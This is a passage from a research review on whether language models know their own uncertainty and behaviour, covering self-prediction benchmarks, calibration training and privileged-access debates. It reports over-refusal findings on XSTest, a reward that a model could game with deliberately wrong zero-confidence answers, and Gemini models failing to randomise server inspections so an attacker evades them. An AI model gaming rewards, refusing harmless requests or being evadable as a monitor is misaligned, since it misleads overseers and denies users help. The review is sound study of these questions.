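$$\text{SelfReflect} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[W_1\bigl(p_J(B_i \mid q, s, B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i \mid q, a^{(1:50)}, B_{-i})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

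Here $q$ is the question, $s$ the summary, $a^{(1:50)}$ the sampled answers, $B_i$ the hidden word, $B_{-i}$ the rest of that answer, and $p_J$ the judge's prediction. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the hidden word is the name of the city. After reading the 50 answers, the judge gives Paris 0.75, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.10. After reading a summary that mentions only Paris, it gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. If all different words count as equally far apart, the distance between these two distributions is their total variation, 0.22. A summary that names all three cities might lead to 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13, reducing the distance to 0.05.

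In tests on summaries of known quality, the score ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities in 94.2% of cases. Asking a model to grade the summaries directly did no better than chance on these pairs. The score was less reliable at checking how likely a model says each answer is. It ranked a summary that said which answer was most likely above a bare list of the same answers in 74.4% of cases.

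Kirchhof and colleagues compared four ways of producing a summary on 3,000 factual questions. The first takes the model's greedy answer. The second asks the model to summarise the possible answers, and the third has it reason about the possibilities before summarising them. The fourth gives the model 20 of its own sampled answers to summarise. The scores in the table are in thousandths.

| Model | Questions with only one answer | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
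|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For the larger models, asking for a summary was no better than taking one answer and ignoring the uncertainty, and often worse. Models trained to reason did no better. QwQ 32B scored 96 for its greedy answer and 105 for its summary, where lower is better.

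The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is already a perfect summary for the many questions that have only one answer in the model's distribution. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B gave summaries with several answers on 36% of the questions even though its samples all agreed. The samples agreed on about 54% of the questions, so the summaries falsely indicated uncertainty in two thirds of those cases. They listed answers that someone might give, including many that the model itself would almost never give.

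The request may have encouraged the extra answers, because a summary of "possible answers" can mean the answers the question allows or the answers the model would produce. The extra answers were useful under the first reading. By one measure, summaries after reasoning contained the correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for greedy answers. Asking the model how often it would give each answer would be a fairer test of self-knowledge.

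*SelfReflect*, a later version of the study, reports that explicit fine-tuning also failed. This may be because a model learns from examples of good summaries to list several options with a likelihood for each, but not to identify which options are in its own distribution for a new question.

Giving the model its own samples worked because the model no longer had to predict its own behaviour. It only had to read a list of answers and describe it, which a different model could have done too. Ten samples worked nearly as well as 20. The summaries were about as good as those written by people. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 with this method, while people who summarised its answers scored 90. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing, presumably because it was bad at summarising. Sampling 20 answers and summarising them took about three times as long as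 producing one answer, which is reasonable for a user who wants to know what else the model might have said.

### Predicting the result of reasoning

A model might be able to predict the answer it will reach before it reasons about a question. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this with ethical dilemmas as part of a benchmark called Introspect-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, A and B. The dilemmas combined six moral conflicts, such as justice against mercy, with different relationships, settings and complications. The researchers kept the 196 on which a panel of three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed strongly.

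Each model then gave three pairs of probabilities for A and B:

- $p$, after reasoning step by step
- $p'$, without reasoning, as a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning
- $p^*$, without reasoning, as a direct reply to the dilemma

Naphade and colleagues averaged the replies over ten runs and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's prediction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')$, and its direct reply, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, were from the result it reached after reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the divergence was much smaller for the prediction than for the direct reply. They conclude that models have access to how they will eventually decide.

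The decisions in this experiment are stated probabilities. The prompts tell the model to reason and then write its probabilities of taking A and B, so $p$ is the average of ten such answers, not a count of how often the model picked A. The experiment therefore compares one self-report with another, and the two can agree perfectly while both are wrong about behaviour. Suppose a model always writes 60% for A after reasoning and correctly predicts that it will. The divergence is zero. If the same model picks A every time it has to choose, the divergence between its actual choices and its prediction is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats.

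GPT-5.2 may have reduced the divergence by being more cautious, without predicting even the probabilities it would state after reasoning. The divergence heavily penalises extreme numbers, so a prompt that makes the model more cautious will often reduce it. If the model gives A a probability of 60% after reasoning and 90% when it replies directly, the divergence is 0.31 nats. A prediction of 70% reduces it to 0.02, but so does a reply of 50%, which requires no knowledge of what the reasoning will conclude. Comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with a constant 50% would show how much of the improvement comes from caution.

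The benchmark's other three tasks are predicting a particular word in an upcoming reply, recognising which prompt produced a text, and guessing a secret word from clues the same model wrote. Across all four tasks, Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). On the dilemmas, a model could gain this advantage just by using percentages in the same way before and after reasoning.

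### Associations, refusals and difficulty

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested 15 models on three tasks and compared their predictions with their actual outputs, but used only one output for each prediction.

In the first, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it was shown candidate words and had to pick those that had been on its list. The best model, o4-mini, classified 63% of the candidates correctly. Ezra and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but most candidates were not on the models' lists, so a model that rejected every word would have scored above 50%. The models instead picked far too many words. "Beach", for example, is plainly associated with "summer", but it may not be among the five words a model writes.

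The second task used about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some that models are supposed to refuse. Each model predicted whether it would answer a question, received the question in a new session, and then judged whether its response had answered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were right only 32% of the time. For nearly all the models, most errors were predicted refusals that didn't happen. The questions came from XSTest, which is designed to catch exaggerated refusals, so many of them may sound more dangerous than they are. A model that judges questions by how they sound would predict too many refusals.

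In the third task, models ranked four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Questions they answered correctly counted as easier than those they got wrong, and within each group, questions with shorter answers counted as easier. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for random rankings. Four models with reasoning averaged 68.3%, and four comparable models without it averaged 68.7%. The reasoning models did answer more of the exam questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%). As with forecasts for programming tasks, a model could reach these figures by recognising which questions are hard in general.

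Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. A small Llama model proposed "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin.

### Answering at a requested rate

All of these experiments ask a model to describe behaviour it already has. An experimenter can instead specify a distribution and check whether the model's samples follow it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split between two options, it gave the likelier option 200 times out of 200.

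In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same behaviour across eight models. They told each model to output "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and called it 100 times for each probability. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it gave "1" twice in 100 calls. The share of "1"s jumped from almost zero to almost one as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

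The models showed preferences when the two options were supposed to be equally likely. Asked to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose "sun". When asked to choose "sun" with 49% probability instead, it chose "moon" every time.

Asking for several outputs in one reply gave better averages because the model could see its earlier outputs and compensate for them, but the results were too regular to be random. If each of ten outputs independently had a 15% chance of being "1", exactly one "1" would appear in about 35% of replies, but most of the models produced exactly one in the large majority of replies.

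Yang and Zhang also gave five models a genetics problem that required them to work out the right rate themselves. An RNA fragment matches genes A and B equally well, and earlier fragments matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times. To keep the totals accurate, a program should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All the models reached this conclusion in their reasoning, but then assigned the fragment to B almost every time.

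A model that describes its strategy as 40% A is correct about the strategy but wrong about how often it picks A. The same could be true of the 60% in the ethical dilemmas, or of any other percentage a model gives for its choices. If the model tends to pick whichever option it rates higher, its stated probabilities will be much closer to 50% than the shares in its samples.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested where the procedure fails. Models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families could not sample evenly from the digits 0 to 9, or from a normal distribution, in 1,024 independent calls. They chose some values, such as 7, too often, and in some cases the order of the options in the prompt affected their choices. But when the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, the models could correctly convert it into a sample. Given 0.639 and a list of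 seven colours, for example, Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts and chose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for even sampling this way. The models could interpret the distribution and do the arithmetic, but they lacked a usable source of randomness.

The decoder samples tokens at random, but a model can use that randomness only through the probabilities it gives to tokens. To choose evenly among ten digits, it would have to give each one a probability of 0.1 when it writes the answer. If it reasons first, it has often already chosen a digit by then, and that digit has a probability close to 1.

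To avoid this problem, Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the ten digits directly. They compared two post-trained models with their base versions, which had only been pre-trained. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the total variation distance from an even distribution, where 0 means exactly even.

| Model | Likeliest digit | Distance from an even distribution |
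|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | 0.77 |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 13.6% | 0.11 |
| OLMo3-7B, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.65 |

The base models came much closer to the requested distribution. Gu and colleagues suggest that post-training may greatly amplify the failure, and Yang and Zhang suspect reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer. That would fit the biased coin example, where a model rewarded for each correct guess should always say heads. It also fits what Nakkiran and colleagues found: how often pre-trained models repeated an answer across samples matched their accuracy better than it did for models trained to follow instructions.

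The comparison doesn't show that base models can follow instructions about probabilities, because a model would also produce an even distribution if it predicted a digit but had no information favoring any particular one. Asking the base models to produce one digit 70% of the time and another 30% of the time would separate the two explanations, since a lack of information alone wouldn't produce that split.

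Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the inspection rates $p_i$ will target the server inspected least often, so the attack succeeds with probability $1-\min_i p_i$. This probability is 75% if all four servers are inspected equally often. It was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected at least one server.

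Neither Yang and Zhang nor Gu and colleagues asked the models to predict these failures. That would be a good test of self-knowledge, because the rate a model is told to produce differs from the rate it actually produces. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were told to output "1" 45% of the time and asked how often it actually would, the correct answer would be about 2%.

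## Training models to report their probabilities and behaviour

Pre-training gives a model no practice at reporting its own probabilities. Later training often rewards correct answers without rewarding accurate statements of confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and only correctness counts, the expected reward is the same whether the model adds "I am 60% sure" or "I am 99% sure".

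Researchers can create the missing incentive for accurate reports by measuring a quantity and training the model to report the measured value. They can measure whether the model's answers are correct, what the model does when they sample it, or a number the network computes internally. A model that learns to report one of these may not be able to report the others.

### Correctness

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answers to arithmetic problems. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with the desired replies. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's measured accuracy on problems of that type. This label is crude and, as Lin and colleagues note, could be low for "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

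The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training problems, so good calibration required higher confidence on the unfamiliar questions. The model's Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence fitted to the training problems and the 0.374 for the token probabilities of its answers. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104). The model had therefore learned something other than copying its token probabilities, but it didn't always improve on them.

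Reinforcement learning needs no prepared replies. The model writes its own, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a score that covers both the answer and the stated confidence $q$. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score from the first section, used as a penalty. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, its expected value is

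$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

As before, this is smallest when $q = p$. Subtracting it from the expected correctness, $p$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27.

With the penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the full reward, a calibrated model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not always favour that answer. A calibrated model whose answer had a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19, on average, but it could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

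Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of those paragraphs. The researchers then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
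| No further training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration term barely reduced accuracy and taught the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. On familiar kinds of question, the model's Brier score was 0.21, modestly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 62.1%. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

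Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the base model to judge the correctness-only model's answers. Its AUROC was 0.66 on the familiar questions, slightly worse than the model that rated itself, and 0.58 on the other sets, where the gap was clear. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the separate judge reached 0.78, while the self-rating model reached 0.67 without a short supervised warm-up and 0.78 with one. A network given only the text of a solution can therefore sometimes learn to rate it as well as the model that wrote it does.

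### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning is limited here because it can only score numbers that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before calibration training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. They call a model's distribution of stated confidence before this training its confidence prior.

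If the model writes the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns $u_i$ on average, the training signal for the value's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes either 90% or 30%. The expected Brier penalties are 0.57 and 0.21, so 30% is much better. If the model writes 30% in one reply out of a hundred, the signal in its favour is about 0.0036. If it writes 30% half of the time, the signal is 0.09, or 25 times as strong.

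Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are correct, the success rate is 0.4, so correct replies get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2. The average target is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, the same as the success rate. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. They use both correct and wrong replies to train the model's confidence, but only correct ones to train its reasoning.

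The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The training problems were mathematical.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, general questions | ECE, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
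| Both | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The supervised stage also improved AUROC, ECE and Brier scores for four other reinforcement-learning methods, without lowering average accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' test results, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.82 even without the supervised stage, though it did not rise in the training run they plot. They argue that a narrow prior stops reinforcement learning from teaching a model to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, but the prior seems only to slow this learning.

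The benefit is clearer on general questions, where the average Brier score was 0.31 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.23 with the two stages together. If the model had always given its accuracy on each question set as its confidence, the average would have been at most 0.25.

### Behaviour

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to predict their own behaviour. They took prompts from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four sources of their benchmark. A helper model proposed edits to each prompt, some meant to change the trained model's answer and others to preserve it. The trained model then answered both versions, and its actual behaviour became the label. When an edit didn't have the intended effect, the helper revised it or abandoned it. The same records supplied questions for the benchmark's other tasks, with about 1,100 to 1,300 examples per task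 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The reward was the task score, from 0 to 1, plus 0.5 for a reply in the right format. For example, a correct prediction that an edit would change the answer earned 1.5, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.5, and an unreadable one earned nothing. For questions about rates, the score depended on the squared error, so the best reply was again the expected value.

Training on all the tasks together raised average skill (the score above the best constant reply) in all three model families. The table also gives an average, calculated from the published task scores, that excludes OUTPUT-PREDICTION and EDIT-PROPOSAL, where the constant reply scores zero.

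| Model | Nine tasks, before | Nine tasks, after | Seven tasks, before | Seven tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

Training raised the models' average performance on the seven tasks to the level of a constant reply, but no higher. There were real gains on some tasks. For example, Llama's skill at choosing which of three edits would change its answer most often rose from −0.058 to 0.112. But much of the overall improvement came from answering in the right format. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the rise in Qwen's raw score, 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

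Training on one task sometimes improved performance on another, in ways that are hard to predict. When Llama trained only on COMPONENT-ATTRIBUTION, which asks which part of a prompt matters most, its skill rose by 0.023 on that task and by 0.206 on choosing between edits. The second gain was larger than when Llama trained on choosing between edits itself. In a separate run, the models learned to predict how a change partway through a long conversation would affect another model's rating of their behaviour. This improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's results on the benchmark but worsened Qwen's.

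Supervised fine-tuning on one task transferred badly to others. When Qwen was trained this way on FLIP-RATE, where the model estimates how often an edit changes its answer, its average skill across all nine tasks fell from 0.108 to −0.019. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the average to 0.129. In the equivalent experiment with Llama, supervised fine-tuning made the model write gibberish on other tasks.

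Training on all the tasks also reduced some models' general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and GPT-OSS's from 73.6% to 68.5%, though Llama's rose from 44.3% to 46.9%.

### Another model as the predictor

Zeng and colleagues also had models trained on FLIP-RATE predict each other's behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, so the stronger model's ability more than made up for any advantage Llama had from what it had learned about itself.

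The result was different for Qwen and GPT-OSS, which are closer in ability. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Qwen had a skill of 0.129 at predicting itself, while GPT-OSS had 0.067 at predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS had 0.125 at predicting itself, and Qwen had 0.085 at predicting GPT-OSS. A difference in general ability can't explain why both models were better at predicting themselves. The advantage could come from a model's access to its own workings, or simply from learning how often its own answers change. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their training improves predictions of behaviour but doesn't consistently produce introspection.

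### Internal probabilities

Geiping trained models to report numbers from inside the network. The twelve question types include four about the next-token distribution at a chosen token:

- the token that the model ranked in a given place, such as third
- the likeliest token other than the one that actually followed, which is the runner-up if the top prediction came true
- the probability of the token that followed
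- the entropy of the distribution

Four more are about intermediate layers, examined with the logit lens. The rest are about routing in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. One question, for example, is which expert the router ranked highest for the word "cat" in layer 17.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers with fixed wording. Each question is about a quantity that the network computes as it processes the text, and the training program uses the computed value as the label. The next stage is on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just written. The model answers an ordinary request and then a question about a token in the conversation, and the program corrects the second answer using a fresh measurement. Without this stage, the model could complete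 the fixed templates but couldn't handle free conversation.

The labels have to be computed from the current model because training changes the quantities they describe. Suppose the model gave "are" a probability of 45% before training and gives it 60% after some updates. A stored label of 45% no longer matches the model's state, so the model can only learn to produce it by guessing from the text. Geiping found that the correct answers to most types of question changed considerably during training, and that where they changed, the trained models mostly gave the new answer.

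Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, measured nearly all their labels once, before training, and found no benefit in refreshing them. On FLIP-RATE, the best AUROC was 0.70 with fixed labels and between 0.51 and 0.67 with refreshed ones. This is probably because small updates leave most of a model's answers the same, even when they change its exact probabilities.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) roughly estimates how many labels can be wrong before this kind of training fails. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour on exam questions with hints. At every step, they made a chosen share of the labels match the model's current behaviour and replaced the rest with random alternatives. When at least 70% matched, the explanations followed the model's changed behaviour more closely than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither. Nobody seems to have found the corresponding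 threshold for training models to report internal probabilities.

### How accurate the reports became

Geiping's main model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B. The table compares it with the lookup rule, a baseline described earlier that gives the most common answer for the token in question. The results are for a model trained only on the four question types about the next-token distribution, after both stages.

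| What the model had to report | Lookup rule | Trained model | Trained model, where the lookup rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token that followed | 26.3% | 36.1% | 25.2% |
| Entropy | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Likeliest token that did not follow | 14.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Token in a given place | 9.1% | 38.2% | 34.6% |

The model learned to name tokens much better than to state probabilities, as one would expect if turning a probability into digits is the hard part. The scoring for probabilities is also strict, because a reply of 35% counts as wrong when the right answer is 36%. Some quantities were nearly impossible to learn. A model trained on the routing questions correctly reported the leading expert's share of the routing weight 8.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the lookup rule.

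To discourage guessing from the text, Geiping gave only a tenth of the normal weight in the first stage to examples that the lookup rule could answer. The last column of the table also checks for this guessing, since the lookup rule would score zero there. But the rule ignores the rest of the passage, and Geiping didn't train another language model on the same labels to see how well it could do from the text alone.

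One test checked whether a trained model could report the router's choice of expert without clues from the text. Processing a passage alone or alongside others slightly changes rounding in the calculations, which can change the chosen expert when two are almost tied. The passage is identical in both cases, so it can't reveal the choice. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it was effectively guessing which. This is weak evidence against access to internal states, because the difference the model would have to detect is tiny. In another test, Geiping forced the router to make different choices. After on-policy training, the models still reported these choices clearly better than chance, except when the replacement for the top expert was completely random.

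### Effects on other abilities

Training LFM2.5 to report token probabilities slightly reduced its accuracy in mathematics, from 83.4% to 82.6% on school problems and from 88.8% to 85.8% on harder ones. Other models lost more accuracy. After the supervised stage, Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy on the same school problems fell from 87.3% to 57.6%, a drop Geiping attributes to poorly tuned training settings.

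The training also made LFM2.5 more likely to report things that hadn't happened. In one test, researchers sometimes add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. Before training, LFM2.5 never reported an added concept. Afterwards, it detected 20.6% of the added concepts, but it also reported a concept in 34.9% of the cases where none had been added.

LFM2.5's better reports of its token probabilities didn't carry over to its other self-reports. Its score on a test of predicting its own behaviour fell from 41.3% to 38.4%. On trivia questions, the ECE of its confidence improved slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18, but the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

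## Whether an accurate report shows access to the model's own workings

A stricter test than Geiping's lookup rule compares the model with a second language model that has learned from the same examples and answers the same questions. If the first model is still more accurate, it probably has information about itself that the examples don't contain.

### Two models trained on one model's behaviour

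Binder, Chua and colleagues ran this comparison in *Looking Inward* (2025). They asked models about a property of the reply they would give to a prompt. For example, they asked for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", which is "u" if the model would continue with "Fuji". They also asked whether the model's reply would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Asking for a property stops the model from simply answering the original prompt. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

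Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For the comparison, they trained GPT-4o on Llama 70B's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples that Llama had received about itself. They also did the reverse.

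| Target model | Accuracy at predicting itself | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, so a lack of ability can't explain why it was 17 points worse than Llama at predicting Llama. More training data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it, so the advantage was not universal.

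Llama might simply have memorised more facts about itself before the experiment. Binder and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the models predicted themselves before training. Accuracy was weak, and only GPT-4o did slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. In a separate experiment, they tested whether a model's predictions follow a change in its behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

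The predictions also followed how often a model gave each reply. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its reply is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Binder and colleagues sampled replies and predictions 20 times per prompt and compared the frequencies. For Llama on animal names, the mean absolute deviation was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. Training the other model on the same behaviour reduced the deviation only to 21.3. The training examples contained only replies sampled at temperature 0, so they didn't show how likely the alternatives were. For other properties, Llama's improvement was smaller.

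This is the closest the experiment comes to a report of an answer distribution. Llama wrote "a" in roughly the right share of samples, but it never wrote "70%". Stating that tendency as a percentage is a further step, and the models in earlier sections were bad at it.

The trained models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training did not consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training task, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

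### Prediction by simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply. Its earlier layers begin to compute a continuation of the inner prompt, and later layers work out the property, such as the second letter of "Fuji", without the model writing "Fuji". This would explain the matching frequencies, because if the internal prediction is spread over "cat", "bear" and "bat", the predicted letters will be spread in the same way. It would also explain the failures on stories, because the model can't compute a whole story in a single pass through the network.

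A model that predicts its behaviour by simulating itself has an advantage because it runs the same network. Song and colleagues, who compared near-identical models on grammar, argue that self-prediction is only an extreme case of similar models predicting each other well. GPT-4o and Llama are quite different, so the 17-point gap between them doesn't answer this objection. Training a model nearly identical to Llama to predict Llama's behaviour would be a better test. If that model predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, similarity could explain most of the advantage.

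Binder and colleagues could accept that explanation and still claim privileged access. A model that can use its own likely reply to answer a different question has information that GPT-4o lacked, even if a twin would share much of it. Later evidence is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, while Naphade and colleagues found one on tasks chosen to depend on a model's arbitrary preferences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

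A different objection comes from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which requires a model's method to beat any outside method that takes no more computation. An outsider who can run Llama can give it the inner prompt and look at the second character of the response. At temperature 0 this method is almost always right, while Llama's prediction is right less than half the time. It also takes less computation than asking for a prediction, because the question contains the inner prompt plus extra text. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, so they seem to have in mind an outsider who can't run the model on the prompt.

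Forecasts are most useful for tasks that take a lot of computation, such as a coding task with 70 tool calls, but a model is least likely to be able to simulate these tasks in a single pass. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a model has access to its short, immediate replies than that it has access to the outcome of long work.

### Temperature

Comșa and Shanahan use a less demanding standard than any test that compares the model with an outside observer. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem fails because it most plausibly imitates how people describe their writing. Gemini's report of its own temperature setting passes because the temperature affects the text on which it bases its answer. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants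 are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples to explain a concept, and they note that Gemini's answers weren't always right. Song and colleagues ran a larger test with four newer GPT and Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked the models for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature was.

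Song and colleagues then gave each sentence and its prompt to all four models and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. The model that had written a sentence judged it no better than the others did. But none of the models beat chance, which weakens the comparison, because a task that is too hard for all of them can't reveal which has better information. The result does show that the accurate examples with Gemini don't generalise to a reliable ability, even by Comșa and Shanahan's standard of accuracy.

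A model with access to its token probabilities should have had an advantage here, because unlikely tokens are more common at high temperatures. In the refund example from the first section, the model's average probability for the chosen token, measured at temperature 1, depends on the temperature used for sampling:

$$\begin{aligned}
T=0.5:&\quad 0.869(0.637)+0.087(0.202)+0.043(0.142)+0.001(0.019)\approx 0.58\\
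T=2:&\quad 0.453(0.637)+0.255(0.202)+0.214(0.142)+0.079(0.019)\approx 0.37
\end{aligned}$$

The two averages would usually be easy to tell apart over twenty such choices. The model that wrote the text computed these probabilities, while another model would have to estimate them from the text. The failure on temperature is therefore also weak evidence that untrained models don't use their past token probabilities, though they may not have identified those probabilities as relevant.

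Comșa and Shanahan's best defence is that introspection may consist entirely of inference. On some philosophical accounts, people learn about their own minds partly by interpreting themselves as they would interpret someone else. Comșa and Shanahan also describe a more useful version of the temperature example, in which a model privately samples several answers to a question, checks how well they agree, and reports its uncertainty. The earlier experiments with summaries of 20 samples suggest this would work. Song and colleagues could reply that an outsider can sample and compare the same answers, so the self-report saves no work.

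### When the input gives the answer away

A task can involve a model's activations without requiring access to them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 8B had to predict labels derived from its own activations. The experimenters took sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her, and divided them into two groups by measuring the model's internal vector for each sentence along a chosen direction. Llama then saw labelled examples and had to label a new sentence. It did well, which looked like a report on its internal state.

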